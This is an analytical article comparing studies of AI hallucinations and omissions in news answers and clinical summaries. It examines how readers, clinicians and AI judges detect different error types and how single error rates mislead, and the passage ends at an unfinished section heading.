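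The team used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A consistent chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rewords the question. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026 about a chatbot accuracy test, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which are probably the same five.

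The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer. The report's title therefore makes day-to-day reversals sound more common than they were.

Several of the other problems were errors that a chatbot could repeat every day. Some answers presented outdated information as current, and others described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For example, a chatbot could give a parent in Scotland the English rule 70 days in a row without contradicting itself.

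An answer should change when the facts do. If a benefit goes up on Monday, a chatbot that was right on Sunday should give a different figure the next day. Anyone who measures consistency therefore needs to know the correct answer on each date. Daily testing also can't show on its own whether an answer changed because of chance, new search results or an update to the model. To isolate chance, a tester would have to ask the same question several times within a few minutes.

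### Two summaries of the same patient

In a hospital, different versions of a summary could lead two doctors to treat the same patient differently. In a medRxiv preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, across a system of seven hospitals. The name is probably short for Inpatient Insights, an Epic tool that Inova Health System has also introduced, according to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026).

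Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters, including 385 pairs in which the tool had regenerated a summary. It reports that 32.7% of the pairs had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning.

| How the two summaries compared | Share of pairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 32.7% | 126 |
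| Different wording, same meaning | 5.2% | 20 |
| Different meaning | 62.1% | 239 |

When the wording changed, the meaning nearly always changed too. But the summaries contained about 60 separate facts on average, and a single missing detail would be enough to make two of them differ in meaning, so the 62.1% is not the share of pairs that contradicted each other. If one summary lists a penicillin allergy and the other leaves it out, every sentence in both may be true, but only the doctor who reads the first will know about the allergy. Some differences may even have been correct, if staff had added notes to the record between the two summaries.

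#### How much of the record the tool used

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this "cherry-picking" and says the tool ignored the rest, but the figure alone doesn't show that. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good selection could leave most of them out.

The earlier Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues studied was designed to use only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics. Its input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). A coverage figure doesn't show whether the unused notes contained anything the next doctor needed, which is the important question. If the newer tool selects different notes each time, that could also explain some of the differences between its summaries.

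#### How the team counted hallucinations

To check the summaries, the team built an automated detector that split them into single facts, called "atomic content units", and checked each one separately. They developed it on 30 summaries and then compared its judgments with physicians' on five others, which contained 295 units. The detector and the physicians agreed on 286 units (96.95%). The team then ran the detector on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

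The 96.95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the units were presumably correct. If 11.79% of the units in the five summaries were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still have agreed with the physicians about 88% of the time. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine units. If the detector made mistakes at the same rate in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate could be as low as about 9%, if all the mistakes were false alarms, or as high as about 15%, if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are also a small sample of a hospital system's patients.

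The evidence therefore supports an estimate of roughly one unit in ten, but not a figure as precise as 11.79%. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", which is too strong because most of them were judged only by software.

In the team's survey, 45.9% of the clinicians who responded were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Some may have checked a few summaries and found them accurate. But the tool so often writes something different the second time that a careful check of one summary is limited evidence about the next, even for the same patient.

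### Disagreement as a warning sign

Variation between answers is a problem for people who see only one, but it can help someone who collects several to spot guesses. In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks a model the same question several more times and compares each sentence of the first answer with the new answers. If the model has learned a fact well, the new answers should repeat it, but guessed details will probably change each time. The method doesn't need a source to check against or access to the model's inner workings.

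A later method, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers with meaning *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

The entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. Suppose the usual starting dose of drug A is 5 mg, and someone asks a chatbot for it five times. The table shows four possible results, with the answer the user originally received listed first.

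| Five answers (mg) | Entropy | What the check suggests | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | Trust it | Right |
| 50, 5, 20, 10, 5 | 1.92 | Doubt it | Wrong |
| 5, 10, 5, 20, 50 | 1.92 | Doubt it | Right |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | Trust it | Wrong |

The check works in the first two rows and raises a false alarm in the third, where the user loses only the time it takes to look up the dose. In the last row, the check makes matters worse, because a user who sees the same wrong dose five times trusts it more than before.

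Comparing whole documents would also produce too many alarms. For the hospital summaries, a check for any difference in meaning would flag about 62% of the regenerated pairs. It would be more useful to compare each pair fact by fact and show the doctor only the facts that changed.

### Errors that a model repeats

Liew and colleagues call an error "transient" if the model lacks the relevant knowledge and gives varying answers. They call it "stubborn" if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer with high confidence, as in the last row of the table. They suggest that a model makes stubborn errors when it has memorised a mistake or a misleading shortcut.

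Their formal definition uses the embedding of the question, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Let *x* be the embedding, ε a small random change to it, and P the model's probabilities for its possible answers. A wrong answer is stubborn if

E[D(P(·|*x*) ‖ P(·|*x* + ε))] ≤ δ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, E is the average over the random changes, and δ is a small threshold. In other words, slightly disturbing the question barely changes the model's answer. Well-learned facts also meet this condition, so a check that looks only at how stable the answers are can't tell them from stubborn errors.

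Rewording the question can expose some of these errors, including those that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions. Asking a second model can also help, as in Naser's test of scholarly references, but models that have learned the same popular misconception will give the same wrong answer.

Liew and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. Their hypothesis is that a model learns a true fact from many different contexts, so its knowledge of the fact doesn't depend on any one narrow pattern, whereas a memorised error is more fragile. The method has three steps:

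1. The model answers a question such as "Who directed *Inception*?", and separate software picks out the name in the answer.
2. The method adds random noise to the embedding of the question.
3. It calculates a *gradient* with and without the noise. The gradient shows how adjusting the numbers in the model's last block would change the probability of that name.

The score is ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g′*)), where *g* is the original gradient and *g′* is the gradient with noise. It is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction, which Liew and colleagues treat as a sign of error. They report that the score detected confident errors significantly better than entropy-based methods did. The score is meant to estimate how sharp the model's error surface is around an answer. In a separate measurement, that sharpness was on average 2.5 times as great for stubborn errors as for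 facts.

Relying on an average difference can lead to mistakes about individual answers, and the hypothesis suggests which ones. A model also learns a myth from many contexts when the myth appears on thousands of web pages, so it might look like a fact. A true but obscure detail that the model saw only once might look like an error.

The method also examines names, so it would need adapting to catch a wrong dose. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a developer could build it into a product, but a hospital that buys a closed commercial tool could not run it.

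## Which kinds of error do readers and reviewers catch?

Most people who read machine-written text can't inspect the model, and they rarely ask it the same question repeatedly. They rely on the text, what they already know, and sometimes the source. Whether these are enough to catch an error depends on the kind of error.

| Error | What a reader needs to catch it | What might raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
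| Self-contradiction | Both statements | The second statement, if the reader remembers the first |
| Contradiction | The matching line of the source | A value that looks implausible |
| Invented source | A search for the work | Often nothing |
| Unsupported claim | The whole source | A claim that doesn't fit the situation |
| Omission | The whole source, or independent knowledge of what should be there | The absence of something the reader expected |

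In the running example, a reader can catch the wrong dose by checking one line of the note, but has to read the whole note to be sure that nothing supports "is tolerating it well" or to find everything the summary left out. An expert can sometimes spot an omission without reading the whole note because they know what belongs in a summary. Expertise should therefore help most with omissions and least with invented sources, which even an expert has to look up.

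### Doctors correcting discharge papers

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv, October 2026) provides the most direct comparison between two kinds of error. It reports a randomised trial of 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department. For one group, staff prepared the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts for clinicians to correct. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

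The clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Such an error might occur if a doctor typed "CP" for chest pain and the model expanded it to "cerebral palsy". Both meanings are standard, and both could appear in a child's record.

These are small numbers. If we treat every error as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 93% for the additions and from about 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The intervals don't overlap, so the clinicians in this department probably were better at catching additions than wrong abbreviations. However, a clinician who misses one wrong abbreviation may well miss the next, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals. The trial also covered only one hospital and one model, and other hospitals use other shorthand.

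One likely explanation is that the clinicians had just seen the child and could tell from memory, without searching the record, that an event was invented. Similarly, in the Seoul study of discharge notes, five of six physicians removed the one procedure that nobody had performed. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because clinicians who already know what the sentence should say may read the right phrase in its place. The trial didn't test either explanation.

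If doctors catch additions by remembering the consultation, the next doctor to read the note will catch far fewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* notes that two of the three AI scribes in the audit by Fox and colleagues recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. The doctor who made the call should see at once that this is impossible. A specialist who reads the note a month later may not know it was a call, and would then assume that a colleague had examined the patient. The doctor who was there is therefore best placed to remove an unsupported claim, and hospitals shouldn't assume that later readers will find what that doctor missed.

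#### What the corrections left behind

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 4 unsupported additions and 16 wrong expansions got through. A manager who looked only at the number of edited drafts could overestimate how carefully they were reviewed, because a doctor can rewrite three sentences for style without checking any facts. Yesil argues that hospitals should compare the unedited drafts with the final records and look for the errors that remain, which seems right.

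The trial's assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records meant for physicians as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but the AI group had only 58 records, so its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%. In a department that discharges 20,000 children a year, that would be 1,000 records.

The trial's main outcome was how well families understood what they had been told, and the AI drafts made no detectable difference to it. The estimated difference was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10, so the trial couldn't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The researchers measured whether the family's understanding agreed with the record, so a family that believed a mistake in the record could still score well.

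### Doctors replying to patients

The paediatric figures cover errors that the model put into the text. The best-known evidence on omissions is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the 18 drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

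In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed on average two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, so this overall impression wasn't unreasonable, but it didn't show whether the doctors had caught the faulty ones.

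The omissions apparently didn't get past more doctors than the factual errors did. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, which makes at least 52 misses out of 80, or 65%. The overall average was only slightly higher, so no single draft can have got past many more than 15 doctors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also concludes from this experiment that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of each kind of error, and suggests that people, unlike software, don't have a special difficulty with omissions.

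Four drafts are weak evidence for that conclusion. Because 20 doctors read them, we know fairly well how hard those particular drafts were, but the four included both kinds of error, so there were at most three examples of either. A slightly subtler omission could have reversed the result. The doctors could also see the patient's message when they checked a reply for omissions, and a doctor who reads about an alarming symptom knows from training what the reply should advise. The missing penicillin allergy is harder to catch, because medical training doesn't tell a doctor what a particular patient is allergic to.

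Comparing the two-thirds figure with the paediatric trial also doesn't show that doctors catch additions better than omissions, because both the task and the patients differed. Clinicians in the trial were correcting papers for children they had treated, while doctors in the simulation were answering made-up messages from strangers. Either difference could account for the gap.

### Scientists reading about their own papers

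Scientists reading answers about their own papers have about as much independent knowledge as a reader can have. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied how such scientists judge a system that answers questions about research papers. Working with three experienced scientists on 68 questions and answers, they listed 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine several papers correctly. They then watched and interviewed ten more scientists from various fields who were assessing answers about their own work.

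The scientists noticed wrong statements and incomplete answers without prompting. The list of error patterns seemed to help them see problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and citation errors.

Readers need different knowledge to catch different errors. One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it to regular use. The answer described a test in which only 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. An expert judged this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, which provided most of the lessons that improved the array. A model developer who reviewed the answer also noticed that it lacked crucial information, but missed the error in the order of the tests. A reader with neither kind of experience would probably have been satisfied with the answer because it seemed precise.

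Knowing a field isn't enough to tell whether a particular reference exists. An expert may even be more inclined to accept an invented reference if it pairs a familiar author with a familiar topic. A list of error types that includes "fabricated citations" reminds the expert to search for the reference.

The evidence that the list helps is only suggestive. Ten scientists took part, the study was qualitative, and some of the improvement may have come from just rereading the answers. Still, a checklist takes little effort to use, and a randomised test would be easy to run. Half the reviewers would get the list, the other half would get the same extra time without it, and both groups would review answers with known errors.

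Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier survey of studies that used people to evaluate computer-generated text, in which only 28% of the studies used experts in the subject. Non-experts can judge whether a text reads well and can compare it with a source they are given, but they have trouble noticing what is missing from an answer that comes without a source. Studies that rely on them will therefore tend to undercount omissions.

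### What the public checks

Members of the public usually have neither the expertise nor the record. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey published a review in *Current Opinion in Psychology* of research on people who take advice from chatbots. According to the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), the review separates three things that studies often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting other sources) and reliance (using the answer in a decision).

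The separation is useful because errors escape at different points. An omission usually escapes at the first point, since a smooth and accurate answer gives the user no reason to doubt it. The outdated count of NATO members could survive verification because the page Copilot cited contained the same outdated number. A user can also doubt an answer but rely on it anyway, for example if a form is due that night and there's no time to check. Surveys that measure only whether people trust chatbots can't distinguish these cases.

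Opening a link is the easiest way to verify an answer. In a nationally representative UK survey that Ipsos ran for AOP, a publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one link to a media site in a response. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, gives higher figures for Google, with 34% for a search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, its conversational search. An AI Overview made users 18% less likely to click through to a source.

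Publishers lose money when people don't click, so the association has an interest in the result. The figures also describe what people said they would do, not what they did. They count only links to media sites, so someone who would check a tax rule on a government page might not appear in them. The figures still probably overstate how much people check, because people open links for many reasons, including to read more about something they already believe, and one click can confirm at most the claims that cite that page.

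People who set out to evaluate an answer can still go wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. They often mixed up criteria that the instructions kept apart, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant or supported. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and let through answers that were wrong but well written. Someone who only wants to know whether to take a tablet with food will probably look less hard than these evaluators, whose job was to find fault.

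When members of the public have no source and don't search for one, the errors they catch depend largely on what they already know. Anyone who had followed the news in May 2025 would have noticed the error if a chatbot named Francis as the current pope. The Czech couple who read that surrogacy was banned would have asked because they didn't know the law, so they were unlikely to notice that the answer was wrong.

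### Can software find what is missing?

Software doesn't get tired, and it can read a hundred-page record for every summary. It already does well at checking whether links work and whether cited cases exist, but it does less well at finding omissions.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. For the poems, the instructions presented the shortened copy as a student's recitation from memory. The models did not have to judge which lines were important, and an ordinary file-comparison program could have done the task perfectly.

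The team scored the models by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the listed lines that really were missing) and recall *R* (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model can't get a high score by listing the whole document, because its precision would be very low. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It did well on numbers (95.4%) and poems (87.3%) but badly on code (30.9%). GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

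The same kind of model was much better at finding added text than missing text. Three models had F1 scores of nearly 99.5% at finding Harry Potter lines inserted into the poems, but between about 30% and 74% at finding missing lines of poetry. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a concern because the most important case is a good summary with one dangerous gap.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, because a missing line leaves the model nothing to attend to. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the team put a marker wherever a line was missing. Nobody can add such markers to a real summary without knowing where the gaps are, but a template with fixed lines such as "Allergies: not stated" would serve much the same purpose for facts that every summary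 should contain.

These models are now old, and a current one would probably do much better at comparing two poems. It matters more whether models can find missing facts when the source and the summary use different words, and two papers from August 2026 suggest that this is still difficult for them.

#### Clinical notes with a known gap

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this in medicine, which required notes that were certainly missing a particular fact. Clinicians' notes in public collections couldn't serve as the standard, because when AI models audited 98 of them against transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. By the audit's strict criteria, which go beyond what a good note must contain, doctors also leave out a great deal.

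The team therefore repaired the notes, made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact, and asked AI judges to assess both versions. A judge's score on each kind of error was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note lower, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on removed facts.

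In practice, a judge sees only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The table gives results for 293 notes with an omission and 112 complete notes. Its last column applies the resulting rates to a hypothetical hospital where 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission.

| What the AI judge does | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | In 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% | 10 correct flags, 80 false alarms |
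| Also checks whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% | 40 correct flags, 286 false alarms |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each in the note, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 25 correct flags, 24 false alarms |
| Does the listing and looking in a single step | 36.9% | 6.2% | 37 correct flags, 56 false alarms |

Simply telling the judge to look for omissions made it more likely to flag any note, even a complete one. Listing the facts first worked better because the judge could then check for each fact ("is the penicillin allergy in the note?") instead of answering an open question ("is anything missing?"). Still, both improved methods missed well over half of the omissions.

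The evidence that the separate steps raise fewer false alarms is thin, because the rates of 2.7% and 6.2% represent only 3 and 7 of the 112 complete notes. The team also settled the rules for flagging a note after seeing results from this set. On consultations it had held out, the method with separate steps caught 20.6% of omissions. The team ran the simpler judges in the first two rows without extended reasoning to match what such checks cost in practice. When two of the eight designs were rerun with a Gemini model that couldn't switch reasoning off, both still did far better on added and altered facts than on omissions.

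#### Suggesting additions is not finding gaps

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar weakness outside medicine, when AI reviewers check the lists of acceptable answers that language models write for tests. A list of synonyms, for example, might include a wrong word or lack a right one. Small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models readily suggested additions, about one per list even when the list was complete, but when two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10–15% of the time.

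A frontier model detected wrong entries only about one and a half times as often as missing ones, but most of this apparent improvement in balance came from its greater tendency to add entries to any list. Its rate of detecting omissions was statistically indistinguishable from its false alarm rate. A reviewer like this could make a patient summary longer without restoring the missing allergy.

An AI reviewer's approval is therefore much better evidence that a text contains nothing wrong than that it leaves nothing out. Badly designed scoring instructions can make this problem worse, as they did in Gringras's test.

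The method that lists facts in separate steps names the missing fact in each flag, an advantage that its detection rate doesn't reflect. A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy not in summary" can check it against the record in seconds. In ten cases where this method disagreed with the best of the eight simpler judges, a physician sided with this method every time. The physician didn't know which was which, but was one of the paper's authors. Neither improved method could reliably handle a fact that was missing from its proper place but mentioned in passing elsewhere. For example, a summary might leave the allergies section empty and mention on the last page that the patient avoids penicillin. Software that finds the word "penicillin" may count the fact as present, but a doctor in a hurry reads only the empty section.

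## What does a single error rate hide?

Suppose a hospital tests two systems, Terse and Chatty, that summarise patients' notes. Each summarises 100 notes and makes 10 errors. Terse left out nine facts that the next doctor needed and invented one. Chatty invented nine and left out one. The systems have the same error rate, but doctors need to take different precautions with each. A doctor can catch Chatty's inventions by checking each statement in the summary against the note, but that check would miss nine of Terse's ten errors.

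Precision and recall distinguish the systems. For summaries, *precision* is the share of statements that the notes support, and *recall* is the share of needed facts that the summaries contain. Suppose each note has 10 needed facts, 1,000 in all, and the summaries give one fact per statement.

| | Terse | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts included | 991 of 1,000 | 999 of 1,000 |
| Statements written | 992 | 1,008 |
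| Precision | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Recall | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Inventions per statement written | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Many studies report something like the last row as a "hallucination rate". By that measure Terse looks about nine times as good as Chatty, because omitted sentences count neither as errors nor as sentences written. Chatty could also halve its rate to 0.45% without fixing any of its nine inventions, by adding 1,000 true but useless statements such as "The patient attended the clinic".

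Combining precision and recall into one score, such as F1, brings back the original problem. Terse and Chatty both get 99.5%.

### What the 45% of news answers had wrong with them

The best-known error rate for AI and the news is 45%, from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It is the share of answers in which journalists found at least one significant issue, roughly meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. The 271 journalists rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results, including the 45%, cover 2,709 answers from May and June 2025. The assistants were answering 30 common questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

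The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says in its headline that assistants misrepresent the news "45% of the time". That figure combines several kinds of problem, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the answers got the news wrong. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, was a significant problem in 20%, and missing context in 14%. In smaller shares of answers, the assistant presented opinions as facts or added its own opinions. The shares add up to more than 45% because one answer can have several problems.

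An answer could have a significant sourcing issue because the cited page didn't support it or because it didn't link to a specific page, so a correct answer could count towards the 45%. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini's answer said that such a well-known fact didn't need a link. A missing link makes an answer harder to check, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief. Another Gemini answer, given to the BBC, said that a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned only selling and supplying them. That error could make customers think they were breaking the law.

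Another figure in the study fits the headline's wording better. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant factual errors or misquotations.

#### Why Gemini scored 76%

The study's appendix gives counts for each assistant, which produce these rates of significant issues:

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts, not counting quotations | Missing context |
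|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall error rate but the fewest significant problems with general factual accuracy. However, it got quotations wrong more often than the other three assistants, and with quotations included, all four had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Without Gemini, the overall error rate would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

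Gemini's 76% total came mainly from two sourcing problems. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to Radio France" with no Radio France link. The test may have encouraged such claims, because each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its sources. People who don't make that request might see fewer false attributions. The 76% shows that Gemini's answers were often hard to check, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini got a story wrong.

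Copilot and ChatGPT are a real version of Terse and Chatty. Their total error rates differ by one percentage point, which gives little basis for choosing between them. But Copilot's answers lacked context more than twice as often as ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT had more trouble with sources.

An overall error rate can also hide which problems have changed. Among answers that only the BBC evaluated, the rate fell to 37%, from 51% in its first study, which used answers from December 2024. Over the same period, Gemini's rate of missing context fell from 36% to 5%, but its rate of sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. Gemini's developers would need the separate figures to know which problem still needed work.

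#### A list of 38 failures

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which accompanied the study, breaks the problems down much further, into 38 types of failure, 14 of which involve sourcing. It separates facts that an assistant made up from facts that it took from a source and distorted. It also separates leaving out an important detail from leaving out an important point of view. Some types, such as an over-confident tone, aren't factual errors.

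One mistake can belong to several types. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor an EU policy of that name exists. The toolkit gives this as an example of a made-up fact, but it is also an invented link, so adding up the errors by type would count it twice. The list of types is therefore better for finding out what went wrong than for producing a new total.

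In another answer in the study, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. Scientists had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. ChatGPT had the right count but divided it by the wrong total, and readers can make the same mistake with error rates.

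### Two rates with different denominators

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported separate rates for hallucinations and omissions. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, using 18 versions of their prompts and software. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

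| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Sentences in the notes | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Total sentences | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate was only a little more than twice the hallucination rate. This is because omissions were measured as a percentage of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

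Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm if nobody corrects them. That is true of individual errors, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But the notes had 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a patient's note was more likely to have an important gap than a major hallucination. The omission count may be somewhat inflated, because people often discuss one fact over several sentences. Even so, major omissions would still be more common unless each missing fact accounted for more than three omitted sentences on average.

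The denominator also affects comparisons between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range comes from differences between models and tasks, but some of it is arithmetic. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

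1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

The same set of notes could have a hallucination rate of 1.47% or about 35%, depending on whether researchers count the sentences or the notes that contain hallucinations. The true share of notes may be lower than 35%, because errors often cluster in the same notes, but a company advertising the product would have a reason to prefer the 1.47% figure.

### Are inventions worse than omissions?

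Three other studies of medical notes give different answers.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. They compared each note with a list of facts it should contain. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.

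The method partly explains that result. A list of expected facts is good for finding what is missing, but it has no entry for a test result that a scribe made up. The team noticed some invented test results, but a score based on the list will tend to undercount them. Omissions featured in 9 of the 13 most severe errors (69%), close to their share of all errors, so they were not especially mild.

The only error that the team thought could have led to death doesn't fit neatly into one category, because the scribe's note both changed the doctor's plan and omitted part of it. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and a specific intravenous antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. According to the note, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection. The note also left out the drug and the dose.

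In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors reviewed summaries that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had written for 100 emergency visits. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. An inaccuracy contradicted the original note, while a hallucination added a detail the note didn't address. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, hallucinations had the lowest average score (0.42), followed by omissions (0.67) and inaccuracies (0.70).

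Yet the worst error was a hallucination. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. It made this error by filling in a blank left where identifying details had been removed from the record. At least 15 of its 48 hallucinations had the same cause. A hospital using complete records wouldn't have those blanks, so the study probably overstates how often GPT-4 would hallucinate there, and may also overstate how bad the worst hallucination would be.

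The third study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), took place in working clinics. Doctors in California reviewed 356 drafts that an AI scribe had written for their own appointments in July and August 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They gave 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions one of the two highest severity ratings. Hallucinations were therefore twice as likely to be rated serious, though with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

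Omissions were the most common error in that study only because Taylor and colleagues split errors of commission into two categories, hallucinations and "accidental inclusions". The second category covers things that someone said but the scribe recorded wrongly. In one case, the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The 33 accidental inclusions and the hallucinations add up to 74 errors of commission, compared with 64 omissions. The doctors may also have missed some omissions, since they were relying mainly on memory.

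#### Why the studies disagree

How serious omissions are depends on the task. Most of what people say in a consultation can safely be left out of the note, so a typical omission is minor. But in Wu and colleagues' test of medical advice, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. A model writing a note selects from facts it has been given, while a model giving advice has to supply each necessary test or warning, which the patient's question may not mention. A missing step in a treatment plan is also more likely to matter than a missing sentence of conversation.

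Studies also define hallucination differently. Asgari and colleagues counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any case in which a model generates misleading medical content. Only this broader definition could cover a summary that misleads by leaving out an allergy. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, notes that some researchers include omissions in their hallucination rates.

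These studies suggest that in notes written from consultations, an invention is more likely than an omission to be serious, but omissions can still account for more of the serious errors because they are so common. The studies can't settle whether inventions are worse in general.

### When fixing one kind of error makes another worse

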